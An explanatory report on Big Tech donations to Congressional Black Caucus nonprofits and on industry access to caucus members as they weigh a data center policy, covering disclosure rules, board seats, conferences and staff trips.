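# Big Tech donations to Congressional Black Caucus nonprofits and the caucus's decision on data centers

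## What was reported, and who received the money

Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft have disclosed about $1.6 million in gifts since the start of 2025 to two nonprofits with close ties to the Congressional Black Caucus, the organization of Black members of the US Congress. Donald Shaw (2026) reported the total in *Black Caucus Groups Take $1.6 Million From Big Tech*, published October 2 on the news site Sludge. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation received $1.27 million, and the Congressional Black Caucus Institute received $350,000. Caucus members chair both boards. Neither nonprofit answered Shaw's request for comment.

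The gifts matter because all four donors build and run data centers, and the caucus's members were trying to agree on a policy toward data centers before the new Congress begins in January 2027. Their decision has become more important since Shaw wrote. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and on November 24 the Congressional Black Caucus (2026) announced that it would start the new term with a record 68 members, up from 62 in October. Six of the 68 are senators, and the caucus expects its members to chair key House committees. As of that date, its press feed listed no statement on data centers.

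A data center is a building full of computers that store data and run online services. Companies have built them for decades, but AI has multiplied them because it needs so much computing. Training a large AI model requires thousands of specialized chips running together for weeks or months, close enough to one another to exchange results quickly. Each question put to the finished model takes more computing, so the need for chips grows with the number of users. These chips draw far more electricity than ordinary servers and turn nearly all of it into heat, which the operator has to remove, often with water. The largest data centers use as much electricity as a city, which makes them hard for neighbors and electricity customers to ignore. In late August, Axios's *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) described the backlash against data centers as becoming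 a defining issue of the midterm elections. Build American AI, a pro-industry advocacy group, had about $50 million in cash and was about to start a campaign for data centers in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin.

### Sludge and its method

Sludge covers money in politics and asks its readers for donations and paid memberships. It typically uses public filings to add up what a company gave, then reports the total alongside something the company wants from lawmakers or is in trouble for. One earlier story about the same nonprofits, *The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation Has a New Corporate Megadonor*, covered Amazon's giving at a time when the company faced allegations of illegal anti-union work. Black Agenda Report, a left-wing site, republished that story and called the foundation a "slush fund" in its own introduction.

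The evidence for the gifts is solid because the companies themselves disclosed them in public LD-203 reports. Lobbyists and the organizations employing them must file these reports on certain political contributions and gifts connected with federal officials. The evidence linking the gifts to the pending decision is weaker, because the method only places the two side by side, which doesn't show that they are related.

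Shaw alleged no illegal act by any donor or recipient, reported no gift to the caucus itself, and did not claim that any lawmaker had promised a vote. A reader who sees only the headline could easily think the caucus received money, since "Black Caucus Groups" sounds a lot like "the Black Caucus". Four separate bodies use the name, and the rules on company money differ for each.

### The caucus

The House classes groups like the Congressional Black Caucus as congressional member organizations, informal groups that lawmakers form to pursue shared legislative goals. Under the Committee on House Administration's *Eligible Congressional Member Organizations' Handbook* (2023), they have no separate corporate or legal identity. A large group can qualify for a dedicated account to pay its staff, but the money comes from the public allowances that members receive to run their own offices. If the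 group overspends, its chair personally owes the difference. The group may not accept private in-kind support of any monetary value for an official activity.

The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) allows members to cooperate with a nonprofit close to their caucus, as long as public and private funds stay "absolutely separate". The caucus and the nonprofit may not co-sponsor an event. The nonprofit may not use House offices or staff time, and the caucus may not accept the nonprofit's resources for its own activities. In one of the manual's examples, a trade association offers to sponsor a caucus by lending it staff and hosting weekly breakfasts on its behalf. The members must refuse, but the association may still hold a reception for them if it sends the invitations in its own name.

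House Rule 24 bars private contributions of funds, goods or services to congressional operations, but the House Ethics Committee says in *Member Advisory Groups* that advice from an informal advisory group does not count as such a contribution. A company therefore cannot pay for the caucus's work on data centers, though its executives can tell members what they think the policy should be.

Representative Yvette Clarke of New York chairs the caucus and heads its board of seven officers, listed in the caucus's *2025 Q3 Report* (2025). The caucus takes joint positions on bills and endorses candidates for House leadership posts. In September it condemned the Senate's passage of a college sports bill, and in November it backed Hakeem Jeffries for Speaker. Its stance carries weight partly because of whom its members represent. Their constituents make up more than a quarter of the US population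 and include more than 20 million African Americans, according to caucus figures cited in Good Authority's *Yvette Clarke leads a new era for the Congressional Black Caucus* (2025).

### The foundation

The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation says it is a registered 501(c)(3), the tax code's category for charities. Donors to a charity can generally deduct their gifts. In exchange, the charity must limit its lobbying and stay out of election campaigns altogether. The law does not cap how much a company may give.

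The foundation dates from 1976. It publishes policy research and runs programs that *Sewell elected to Chair of Black Caucus Board* (The Selma Times-Journal, 2022) describes as internships, fellowships and scholarships meant to bring more Black people into public service. Its best-known event is the Annual Legislative Conference, which it holds in Washington each September. Companies may help pay for the conference because it belongs to the foundation, not the caucus.

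Representative Terri Sewell of Alabama has chaired the foundation's board since March 2022. Shaw named four other House members on it: Troy Carter of Louisiana, Steven Horsford of Nevada, Robin Kelly of Illinois and Glenn Ivey of Maryland. The full list in the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Meet the Board* also includes Joyce Beatty, Lucy McBath, Stacey Plaskett and Frederica Wilson. Nine of the 33 directors are therefore sitting lawmakers, and Clarke is an additional member as caucus chair. More than half of the remaining directors list a corporate employer, including Amazon.

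Lawmakers hold the chair and a little over a quarter of the board's seats, so they cannot outvote the other members. RealClearInvestigations' *Caucus Cash* (2024) reports that the foundation has described itself as completely separate from the caucus. The two are legally separate, but there is considerable overlap in people. The caucus's three most senior officers, Clarke (chair), Carter (first vice chair) and McBath (second vice chair), all sit on the board of the foundation, a charity that takes money from the four companies.

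Kelly, Plaskett and Wilson will have left the House by the time the new Congress takes up any data center bill. The caucus's list of incoming members includes newcomers in their seats.

### The institute

The institute's full legal name is the Congressional Black Caucus Political Education and Leadership Institute. It dates from 2000 and is a 501(c)(4), or "social welfare" organization, according to its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024. Donors generally cannot deduct gifts to such a group as charitable contributions, but companies can give it as much as they like. It can lobby without the limits that apply to charities, and it can take part in campaigns as long as they are not its main activity. The institute reported no lobbying expenses and no campaign activity for 2024.

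Representative Bennie Thompson of Mississippi chairs the institute. Shaw names Representative Jim Clyburn of South Carolina as co-chair, while the 2024 return lists him as a director. Cleo Fields, now a congressman from Louisiana, was also one of the 16 board members. The directors are unpaid and each work about an hour a week. Vanessa Griddine-Jones, the executive director, ran the institute full time on a salary of about $224,000.

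The institute says its mission is training. It runs a "boot camp" for Black candidates and campaign workers, and a fellowship that prepares people for jobs in lobbying firms and corporate government relations offices. Its largest expense is its policy conference in Tunica, Mississippi. The August 2025 agenda, included in the Clerk of the House's *Tunica Mississippi Policy Conference*, listed sessions on immigration and on tariffs and budget cuts, a forum with members of Congress, and a clay-shooting contest named after Thompson.

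The institute's accounts for 2024 are worth a closer look.

| Program, 2024 | Revenue | Expenses |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty-First Century Council | $1,946,665 | $283,399 |
| Tunica policy conference | $806,884 | $996,043 |
| Candidate boot camp | $45,000 | $205,071 |
| Fellowship program | $20,000 | $106,326 |

The conference and the training programs all lost money. The Twenty-First Century Council, which the institute describes as a program of policy analysis and research, brought in about two thirds of the institute's total revenue of $2.97 million and cost little to run. The institute reported no contributions or grants that year and recorded almost all its revenue as program revenue. The return does not identify who paid for the council or which companies supported the institute. Finding those companies requires checking their own disclosures, as Shaw did for 2025 and 2026.

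The institute also reported that it had no written conflict-of-interest policy. The tax code does not require one, and not having one is no evidence of wrongdoing. But the institute's chairman and co-chair vote on federal law, and with a written policy the public would at least know what happens when a donor has business before them.

### The political action committee

The last of the four bodies, the Congressional Black Caucus PAC, raises money for elections. It aims to elect more Black members to Congress and also supports other candidates who take up Black communities' concerns. It took in about $8.9 million in the 2024 election cycle, according to ProPublica's *Congressional Black Caucus Pac*.

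Company money is most strictly limited when it goes to a political action committee. Ordinary PACs are subject to federal contribution limits and prohibitions, according to the Federal Election Commission's *Nonconnected PAC Operations, Part 1* (2026). One of the prohibitions covers money from a corporation's own treasury. A company can get around this only to a small extent, by setting up its own PAC to collect voluntary contributions, mostly from its executives and shareholders. That PAC can then give up to $5,000 a year to another committee. Amazon's PAC had given the caucus PAC $25,000 over the years when Sludge looked into it for the earlier story that Black Agenda Report republished.

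The committee appears to be an ordinary PAC, although InfluenceWatch's *Congressional Black Caucus PAC* labels it a super PAC. Super PACs may take unlimited corporate money but may not give to candidates, and the same profile records $199,250 in gifts to 25 House candidates in the 2024 cycle. A hybrid PAC may give to candidates from one account and use another, open to corporate money, for independent spending on elections, but ProPublica shows no independent spending by the committee in that cycle.

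Representative Gregory Meeks of New York has chaired the PAC. When it endorsed Hillary Clinton for president in 2016, its 20-member board included 11 lobbyists and seven elected officials (The Intercept, 2016). Many people took the endorsement for the caucus's own. Keith Ellison, a caucus member who supported Bernie Sanders, publicly objected that the PAC had acted without asking the caucus's members. Critics of the lobbyists' role also complained that the PAC was trading on the caucus's moral authority. Meeks replied that board members represented themselves, not their companies or clients, in remarks that appear in Ballotpedia's *Congressional Black Caucus Political Action Committee*.

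The PAC and the institute share a Washington street address, 413 New Jersey Avenue SE, which can make them harder to tell apart. Shaw's $1.6 million figure does not include money given to the PAC.

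## How the $1.6 million was counted, and how it compares

The $1.6 million consists entirely of disclosed gifts to nonprofits linked to lawmakers. A company that lobbies Congress makes such a gift to an organization that a lawmaker set up, funds, helps run or chose as the recipient, and then lists the payment in a public report. The nonprofit can spend the money on scholarships, research, salaries or a conference, but none of it goes into a lawmaker's campaign account.

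These donations are easy to confuse with other corporate political spending. Campaign contributions go to candidates, parties and ordinary PACs, while donations to super PACs pay for independent election spending, mostly advertising. Lobbying spending pays a company's own lobbyists and any firms it hires to contact officials and do the research and planning behind those contacts.

In 2021 Amazon spent more than $20 million on federal lobbying, according to OpenSecrets figures that Sludge cited, compared with the $1.8 million it gave the two caucus nonprofits.

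### How the LD-203 report works

Congress created the LD-203 report in the Honest Leadership and Open Government Act of 2007, which it passed after the Jack Abramoff lobbying scandal. Lobbyists had to file the first reports by July 30, 2008, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *Congress Releases Updated Guidance Regarding Semi-Annual Reporting of Certain Contributions* (2008). The current rules are in *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), from the Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House.

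A company has to register once it employs a lobbyist and spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. A lobbyist, for this purpose, is someone who contacts officials more than once for an employer or client and, over any three months, spends at least a fifth of their time working for it on lobbying. After registering, the company files an LD-203 report twice a year. Each of its lobbyists files a separate one, even if they gave nothing, because they must also use it to certify that they followed the House and Senate gift rules. Reports for January to June are due by July 30, and reports for July to December by January 30.

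Filers list their campaign contributions to any recipient who got $200 or more from them in the half-year, and gifts of that size to presidential libraries and inaugural committees. They also list payments of the following kinds, for which the guidance sets no minimum:

- payments to an organization that a member of Congress or another senior official established, finances, maintains or controls, or that the official designated to receive the money
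- payments to an organization named for such an official, or to anyone in recognition of the official
- payments for an event that honors or recognizes an official
- payments for a meeting, retreat or conference that officials hold, or that others hold in their name

For each payment, the filer gives the date, the amount, the recipient and the official's name.

It isn't obvious which of these categories fits a gift to the foundation. Under the guidance, an honorary or non-voting board member does not control an organization, but no set number of voting seats amounts to control. Lawmakers hold only a little over a quarter of the seats on the foundation's board. Some payments could instead count as paying for an event that honors officials, since the foundation honors the caucus's members at its Phoenix Awards dinner, according to the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Sponsorship Opportunities*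 (2026), its price list for corporate sponsors.

The choice of category affects how much the public gets to see. A company that considers the foundation to be under lawmakers' control should list everything it pays there. A company that lists only payments for particular events can leave some of them out, and two of the exceptions fit the foundation's activities closely:

- **Tables and tickets.** Buying a table at another organization's dinner does not, by itself, count as paying for the event. The foundation charges between $7,500 and $75,000 for a table at the Phoenix Awards. The exception stops applying if the company becomes a sponsor under the gift rules, or buys so many tables that it appears to be covering the event's costs.
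- **Honorary hosts.** A conference does not count as an official's own event just because the official is its honorary host. Political Law Briefing's *Honoring and Recognizing* (2014), a post on a law blog, concluded that companies rarely have to disclose payments for meetings at all. The foundation describes caucus members as honorary hosts of the more than 100 policy sessions at its Annual Legislative Conference, and it charges $25,000 for a speaking slot at one of them.

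Some gifts don't have to be reported because of who makes them. Registered organizations, their lobbyists and any political committees they control must report. An executive who isn't a registered lobbyist can give personally without filing, and so can a charitable foundation set up by a company as a separate body. The original source is even harder to trace when a gift comes from a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which the donor recommends grants, because the charity appears as the giver. Grantable's *Congressional Black Caucus Foundation*, a profile compiled from tax filings, lists $27.5 million in grants to the foundation from 70 grantmakers between 2020 and 2024, including $1.9 million from a single donor-advised fund. There is no evidence that any of the four companies gave in this way.

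The system relies on companies to report their own payments. The Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House review the reports and ask for corrections, but only the US Attorney for the District of Columbia can enforce the law. Knowingly failing to comply carries a civil fine of up to $200,000, and doing so corruptly carries up to five years in prison. Companies have little reason to invent gifts, so errors are more likely to make the total too low than too high.

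### Adding up the gifts

The most recent reports available when Shaw published his article ran to June 30, 2026, so "since the start of 2025" covers 18 months. Over that period, the four companies gave an average of about $1.08 million a year.

Anything the companies gave from July onward, including late payments for the August and September conferences, is due in the next round of reports. The deadline is Monday, February 1, 2027, because January 30 is a Saturday. Caucus members hope to settle their position before the new Congress begins in January, so they may well decide before the public can see what the companies gave in the second half of 2026.

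Amazon reported donating $760,000, Meta $500,000, Google $300,000 and Microsoft $60,000, for a total of $1.62 million. The foundation received $1.27 million of that and the institute $350,000. The headline figure of $1.6 million is rounded down.

Shaw breaks down the donations by nonprofit only for Meta, which gave $250,000 to each of the two. Subtracting Meta's gifts leaves the combined figures for the other three.

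| Donor | Foundation | Institute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $250,000 | $250,000 | $500,000 |
| Amazon, Google and Microsoft | $1,020,000 | $100,000 | $1,120,000 |
| All four | $1,270,000 | $350,000 | $1,620,000 |

Meta supplied about 71% of the four companies' money to the institute but only a fifth of their money to the foundation. The other three together gave the institute at most $100,000. Even if all of that came from Amazon, it gave the foundation at least $660,000, more than half of the four companies' total to the foundation. By the same reasoning, Google gave the foundation at least $200,000.

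Meta's even split stands out because the institute is much smaller than the foundation. The split may reflect a particular interest in the institute's work or its leaders, or just the price of whatever Meta was sponsoring, but we can't tell which from the totals.

The $1.62 million is a partial count of the data center industry's donations. Utilities have a large stake in data centers, which buy enormous amounts of power and often require new plants and transmission lines. DTE Energy's chief executive spoke at the institute's August conference, and executives from Exelon and Entergy spoke at the foundation's in September, but the total includes no money from these three companies. It also leaves out other technology companies, such as Dell and Cisco, which each have a representative on the foundation's corporate advisory council.

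In another way, the figure is too broad, because it may include donations made for reasons unrelated to data centers. Amazon is also a retailer and one of the country's largest employers, and Meta has a large stake in how Congress regulates social media, so either could have reasons to support the caucus's nonprofits even without data centers. The $1.62 million is the total given by four companies with a stake in the data center question, and shouldn't be read as the amount they spent on that question.

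### What share of the nonprofits' income this is

The foundation's income rose from $6.6 million in 2019 to $31.3 million in 2024, the latest year in ProPublica's *Congressional Black Caucus Foundation Inc*. The four companies gave it an average of about $850,000 a year, or just under 3% of its 2024 income.

The share is about 5% if compared only with the $16.2 million that the foundation classed as contributions. Total income is probably the better comparison, because the foundation now records much of its income under other headings. In 2021 it classed 94% of its revenue as contributions and none as program revenue. By 2024 contributions had fallen to 52% of the total, and program revenue had reached $8.5 million. The foundation might record a company's sponsorship under any of these headings.

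On the foundation's price list, the most expensive package for the Annual Legislative Conference costs $1.5 million, more than the $1.27 million the four companies together gave the foundation in 18 months. The next two cost $500,000 and $250,000. Meta gave $250,000, the price of the third package, but nothing shows that Meta bought it. The foundation asks $150,000 to sponsor a fellow who spends a year working in congressional offices, so the four companies' gifts would pay for eight fellows. The foundation says the conference has nearly 500 sponsors.

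The gifts make up a larger share of the institute's income. They averaged about $233,000 a year, or roughly 8% of the $2.97 million it took in during 2024, and Meta's gifts alone equaled 5% to 6% of that income. These percentages are accurate only if the institute's income in 2025 and 2026 was similar to 2024.

Neither nonprofit would be in danger without the money. The foundation had a 2024 surplus of $8.4 million, about ten times what the four companies gave it in a year. The loss would affect the institute more, since its surplus that year was only $292,000. But it had $6.2 million in net assets, enough to cover more than two years of spending, according to ProPublica's *Congressional Black Caucus Political Education & Leadership Institute*.

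The institute reported receiving no contributions in 2024, although companies reported making them. The discrepancy is almost certainly due to bookkeeping. Amazon reported giving the institute $100,000 in 2021, another year in which the institute reported no contributions. Apart from program revenue, the institute's only income that year was about $34,000 in rent and miscellaneous receipts, so if it recorded Amazon's money that year at all, it must have counted it as program revenue. When Sludge asked about the gift, Vanessa Griddine-Jones, the institute's executive director, similarly said that corporate money went solely to specific institute programs.

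The Congressional Black Caucus Political Education Leadership Institute classed about 97% of its revenue as contributions and none as program revenue in 2017 and 2018, then switched to program revenue in 2019. That label makes a company's support harder to recognize in the accounts. The institute also stated in its 2024 return that it did not have to attach a schedule of contributors.

### The 2010 investigation

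Corporate support for the caucus's nonprofits long predates the AI boom. The New York Times investigated it in an article published on February 13, 2010 (Lipton and Lichtblau, 2010). The article reported that the caucus had turned to companies including Walmart, AT&T, General Motors, Coca-Cola and the tobacco company Altria to pay off the mortgage on its foundation's headquarters, a $4 million town house in Washington. The reporters wrote that most political groups in the city could not legally have taken such direct help from corporations.

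The newspaper calculated that the caucus's political and charitable wings received at least $55 million from companies and unions from 2004 to 2008. Only $1 million went to the PAC, according to the newspaper passage quoted in The New Republic's *The Black Caucus And Corporate Money*. The rest went to the nonprofits, which faced much looser rules on corporate money. Some later accounts misreport the figure. AFRO's *New York Times Questions Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's Fundraising*, for example, attributes the whole $55 million to the foundation.

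The nonprofits' part of the total averages nearly $11 million a year, ten times what Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft have been giving annually. The Times counted every company and union it could find, while Shaw counted only those four companies, so the difference doesn't show that corporate support has collapsed. According to their tax returns, the foundation and the institute together took in between about $7.5 million and $10.2 million a year from all sources from 2013 to 2019, less than the earlier average from companies and unions alone. They passed that average in 2020 and took in about $34 million in 2024. The comparison is approximate because the Times may have included other organizations.

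According to AFRO, the Times also reported that lobbyists and executives from energy companies, including Peabody Energy and Entergy, helped draft a report issued in the caucus's name that included their positions on controversial issues. Entergy executives also spoke at the foundation's conference in September 2026. Help with drafting is closer to evidence of influence than a donation is, because it connects a company to the content of a document, but it doesn't show whether any member voted differently as a result.

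Elsie Scott, then the foundation's chief executive, acknowledged to the Times that the companies wanted to influence members. Altria, which had given caucus charities as much as $1.3 million since 2004, replied that its donations were simply charity. The foundation still uses influence as a selling point, listing "Maximizes your visibility and influence" among the reasons to become a sponsor in its 2026 price list.

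### Amazon's larger gift in 2021

Amazon's known gifts to the two nonprofits peaked in 2021, well before the current fight over data centers. Sludge tracked the gifts from the first one, in 2017.

| Period | Amazon's gifts to the two nonprofits |
|---|---|
| 2017 | $25,000 |
| 2018 | $100,000 |
| 2019 | $135,000 |
| 2020 | $732,500 |
| 2021 | $1.8 million |
| January 2025 to June 2026 | $760,000 |

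Amazon gave more in 2021 than all four companies combined gave in the 18 months Shaw counted. The foundation received $1.7 million of Amazon's 2021 money, equal to 10% of its income that year, and the institute received the rest. Amazon has since given at a rate of about $507,000 a year, a little over a quarter of the 2021 level. The foundation's income has nearly doubled since 2021, so Amazon's money now makes up a much smaller share of it.

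Sludge pointed out that the 2021 increase came while Amazon was fighting antitrust bills in Congress and defending itself against allegations of illegal anti-union activity. But Amazon's gifts rose most steeply in 2020, growing more than fivefold in a year when many large companies pledged money to Black organizations after the murder of George Floyd. Dow Chemical, Target and Truist Financial each gave the foundation more than $1 million in 2020, and the antitrust bills were aimed at big technology companies, not at them. Amazon's political and legal troubles and the broader increase in corporate giving could each explain the timing of its gifts, and both may have played a part.

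The earlier gifts weaken the case that Amazon is giving because of the caucus's decision on data centers. If it were, one might expect its gifts to have grown as the issue became more important, but they are far smaller than in 2021. The gifts fit better with a long-standing relationship that Amazon would value whatever Congress was debating. This reasoning doesn't apply to Meta, Google and Microsoft, because Shaw's figures for them start in 2025 and don't show whether their giving has risen or fallen.

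Tory Hairston, then a vice president of the foundation, told Sludge in 2022 that its donors held a wide range of political views and that the foundation took no position on regulatory matters before Congress. That may well be true, but the concern is about the lawmakers on the foundation's board, who vote in Congress.

### Gifts to other caucuses

Other caucuses also have nonprofits like the foundation. The Congressional Hispanic Caucus Institute, for instance, runs internships and an annual conference with corporate sponsors. Shaw's total covers only the Black Caucus's nonprofits, so it can't show whether the four companies favor them. Anyone could test this by adding up the same companies' LD-203 gifts to other caucuses' nonprofits over the same 18 months. If the amounts were similar, the gifts would look like routine corporate giving in Washington, but if the Black Caucus's nonprofits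 received far more, the timing would look more suspicious.

Amazon's giving in Texas is a small example of how such a comparison might turn out. The company gave money to eight caucuses of Texas state legislators between October and December 2025, according to Transparency USA's *Amazon.com Inc*.

| Texas caucus | Amazon's gift |
|---|---|
| Senate Republican Caucus | $35,000 |
| Texas Republican Legislative Caucus | $35,000 |
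| Mexican American Legislative Caucus | $20,000 |
| Texas Legislative Black Caucus | $20,000 |
| House Democratic Caucus | $10,000 |
| Texas Senate Democratic Caucus | $10,000 |
| Legislative Study Group | $10,000 |
| Innovation & Technology Caucus | $10,000 |

The Black caucus got about 13% of the $150,000, and the two Republican caucuses together got nearly half. In Texas, Amazon spread its money across parties and groups, and gave the most to the party that controls the legislature. This is only weak evidence about the congressional caucuses, because the amounts are tiny compared with Amazon's federal gifts and a company may behave differently in Washington. In Illinois, Amazon provided seed money for the Legislative Black Caucus's nonprofit policy institute, according to a 2021 Crain's Chicago Business report cited by Sludge.

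### The industry's election and advertising money

The gifts are also small next to what the AI industry had available for the 2026 campaign. The advocacy group Build American AI held about $50 million in late August, roughly 31 times what the four companies gave the caucus's nonprofits in a year and a half. The group is separate from the four companies, so the comparison doesn't show their own priorities, but it does give a rough idea of how much money one side of the argument had.

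Technology companies put most of their political money somewhere other than the Congressional Black Caucus. Amazon's recent gifts to the two nonprofits, for example, equal about 2.5% of its federal lobbying budget, if its lobbying spending is still close to its 2021 level.

Small sums can still matter because a conference sponsor can meet representatives in person, while Build American AI has to reach large numbers of voters through advertisements and hope that they put pressure on their representatives. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation lists contact with caucus members and a place in its policy forums among the usual benefits of sponsorship.

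## Boards, conferences and a staff tour

Access is the chance to meet, advise or speak to lawmakers and their staff. Influence is a change in what lawmakers do that would not have happened without the donor's money or access. A company can have a lot of access but no influence, for example if a lawmaker listens to its executive and then votes against the company's position.

Technology companies and utilities have had access to the caucus through seats at its foundation, appearances at two conferences and a data center tour for members' aides. Money accompanied some of this access, but possibly not all of it.

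### Seats at the foundation

Two of the foundation's directors, LaDavia Drane of Amazon and Colette Honorable of Exelon, work for companies with a direct stake in data centers. Exelon owns the electric utilities serving Chicago, Philadelphia, Baltimore and Washington. The board also includes Clarke and nine other House members.

Drane and Representative Troy Carter both joined the board on May 5, 2022, for three-year terms, according to the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *CBCF Announces New Members with Diverse Experience to its Board of Directors* (2022). At the time, Drane worked for Amazon Web Services, the part of Amazon that runs its data centers. Drane, an Amazon executive, and Carter, the caucus's first vice chair, were still directors when Shaw listed the board's members in October 2026.

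The board runs a charity and has no say over the caucus's positions. It usually handles budgets, scholarships and the conference. The foundation doesn't have to publish the board's minutes, so outsiders can't tell whether data centers have ever come up. A seat is probably valuable to a company mainly because lawmakers get to know its representative, and they are more likely to return a call from someone they have worked with for years than from a lobbyist they have never met.

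The foundation also has a Corporate Advisory Council, whose members donate their time and expertise to advise the board on "policy, special initiatives, and leadership development", according to the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Corporate Advisory Council* page. The page lists 38 members, none of them from Microsoft. Seven come from organizations with an obvious interest in data centers: Google, Meta, Amazon, Dell, Cisco, the utility Entergy and the Edison Electric Institute, the trade group for investor-owned utilities.

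The other members come from banks, drug companies, railroads, tobacco companies and Washington lobbying firms. John Mason of the tobacco company Altria chairs the council, which gives him a seat on the foundation's board. Technology companies and utilities make up less than a fifth of the members, so they don't dominate the council, and its members probably disagree about many policies.

The foundation's description of the council mentions policy, but the page doesn't specify which policies the council discusses, how often it meets or whether lawmakers attend. Questions about the council go to the foundation's vice president for resource development, whose department also sells sponsorships. The council may therefore serve partly to keep the foundation in touch with its donors, although the page doesn't list a gift as a condition of membership.

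Sponsors can also meet people who work in Congress through the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's training programs. Besides year-long fellows, companies can sponsor interns who spend nine to twelve weeks in caucus members' offices, for $30,000 per intern. Sponsors of these programs can host a professional development event for the fellows or interns, according to the foundation's 2026 price list. Walmart and State Farm have internship programs named after them. No program on the list is named after Amazon, Meta, Google or Microsoft.

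### The August and September conferences

The institute held its policy conference in Mississippi in August 2026. Shaw reported that the chief executive of DTE Energy, Detroit's electric utility, spoke there on a panel about AI. Regulators generally let utilities like DTE earn a return on the money they invest in power plants and lines, so they can profit from the construction that data centers require.

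The foundation's Annual Legislative Conference followed in Washington from September 16 to 20. Organizers expected nearly 60 House members and several senators, according to *Young Leaders Talk Value of CBCF 55th Annual Legislative Conference* (Green and Anderson, 2026) in the Washington Informer. The caucus had 62 members at the time, so most of the members deciding its position on data centers were probably there. A company would otherwise need dozens of separate appointments to reach so many of them.

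The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation promotes this access openly. On its *Annual Legislative Conference* web page, it invites people to "engage directly with lawmakers" and influence policy decisions that affect their communities. The offer is open to everyone who attends, including residents who oppose a data center and can get to Washington.

Executives from Meta and Microsoft promoted the economic benefits of data centers at the conference, while executives from utilities including Exelon and Entergy discussed energy costs and quality of life, according to Shaw. Dina Powell McCormick, Meta's president and vice chairman, appeared on stage with Carter, whose home state is Louisiana, where Meta has a huge data center project. C-SPAN filmed them, so Carter's constituents can watch what was said, which they couldn't do if the two had met in his office.

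Both the companies and their critics had access to members at the conference. Environmental justice leaders, who campaign against the unequal burden of pollution on poor and minority communities, called for better regulation of AI infrastructure to stop energy bills from soaring in Black communities (Trujillo, 2026, *AI Technology, Infrastructure Dominate Environmental Discussions at ALC 55*, Washington Informer).

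The two sides didn't necessarily get there on equal terms. The foundation's $25,000 price for a speaking slot at a policy session is a small expense for Meta and an impossible one for most neighborhood groups. For some of its other programs, the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation sells more than a slot:

- Sponsors of its policy research center can discuss topics and speakers for selected events with the staff, and can seek places on panels.
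- A $100,000 sponsor of its women's history program or its health summit gets "programmatic involvement" on a selected topic, as well as a place on selected panels.
- A $125,000 sponsor of its June golf tournament, which raises money for scholarships, can bring 12 players and speak briefly at the awards ceremony.

The research center's topics, speakers and panel places need the foundation's approval, so a sponsor can ask for a panel but can't insist on one. The panel places the foundation offers to sponsors of the women's history program and the health summit also need its approval.

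None of this establishes that Meta or Microsoft paid for its executives to speak in September. The price list shows what was for sale, and the LD-203 reports show how much each company gave, but neither links a gift to a speaker. Caucus members could have chosen the speakers themselves, since the foundation says they host and lead the conference's policy sessions. If Carter's office invited Powell McCormick, her appearance is better evidence that he wanted to hear from Meta than that Meta paid for her to speak.

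Powell McCormick would probably have little trouble meeting Carter anyway. In November, after the Democrats' midterm victories, she said that a newly elected governor, whom she didn't name, had asked to meet her about data center investments (Zimmermann, 2026, *Meta president says governor-elect asked to meet about data centers*). Officials have reason to seek out a company that might spend billions of dollars in their state, so it is hard to tell how much of Meta's access comes from its gifts.

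### The data center tour

Between the two conferences, caucus members sent aides on a data center tour organized by the Progressive Policy Institute, a centrist Democratic think tank. Shaw reported that Google, Meta and Amazon have all funded the institute. Anyone who wants to influence legislation has reason to reach aides, because they read the bills, negotiate the wording and advise members before votes.

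The think tank's founder and president, Will Marshall, had already argued in The Hill against a moratorium, a legal halt to new data center construction until stated conditions are met. Marshall (2026) urged Democrats to "face the future with hope, not fear" and to tell climate activists that the country will need more natural gas and nuclear power as well as renewables. The think tank also paid for a local television segment promoting data centers in Virginia. WTKR labeled the segment as paid content in *AI leaders say data centers create opportunity in Virginia on Coast Live*.

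The think tank may have reached these views independently of technology companies' money. Marshall compared the choice facing Democrats to the Clinton administration's support for the early internet, and the think tank was close to that administration long before the dispute over AI data centers. Companies often fund organizations that already agree with them. In that case, the money pays for more tours and television segments without changing the organization's views.

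Aides who help write rules for data centers should know how the cooling works and how many people work there once construction ends, and a visit can teach them both. But a visit can't show them the effect on electricity bills across the region, and a daytime visit may give little idea of the noise at night. The organizer chooses the site and the speakers, so the most useful question about this tour is whether the aides met any neighbors who opposed the project.

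The answer may be in the House's public records. If the think tank paid for the aides' travel, the aides had to file an hourly agenda and details of the trip. The tour took place before the September conference, so those filings were due by early October. If the aides made their own way to a nearby site, they may have had no travel gift to report. Northern Virginia, less than an hour's drive from the Capitol, has the world's largest concentration of data centers.

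The Progressive Policy Institute has previously sponsored trips for aides to London, Berlin and Brussels for meetings on digital trade and intellectual property, according to LegiStorm, a company that compiles congressional records. Several of the trips cost $3,031 per traveler, and the aides worked for members of both parties.

### Other staff trips on AI

Congressional aides had many other offers to learn about AI at someone else's expense. These trips give some idea of what is normal.

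| Sponsor | Destination and date | Whom the aides visited or met | Ties to industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITI Institute | Austin, late May 2026 | Google, Nvidia, Dell, Samsung | Belongs to a technology trade group |
| Center Forward | Seattle, San Francisco and Vancouver, from July 29, 2026 | Salesforce, Amazon, Uber, Helion Energy and others | Salesforce and Amazon have funded it |
| Innovative Future Collective | San Francisco, Los Angeles, New York and London, 2025 to early 2026 | Meta, Amazon, Palantir, Anduril and others | Lobbyists fill most of its advisory committee |
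| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | Cambridge, Massachusetts, March 31 to April 2, 2026 | MIT faculty | A university |

The Austin trip attracted attention because of its timing. Four days after the aides returned, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft bill that would have required large AI developers to undergo safety audits but barred states from passing new AI regulations for three years. The ITI Institute's parent organization, which had lobbied for federal rules to override state ones, praised the draft. Shaw (2026) reported in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that the dozen guests included senior lawyers from the House subcommittee that oversees AI. Nobody writes a bill that long in four days, so most of it can't have come from the trip. The companies could still have used the visit to argue for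 changes before the release or during the negotiations that followed.

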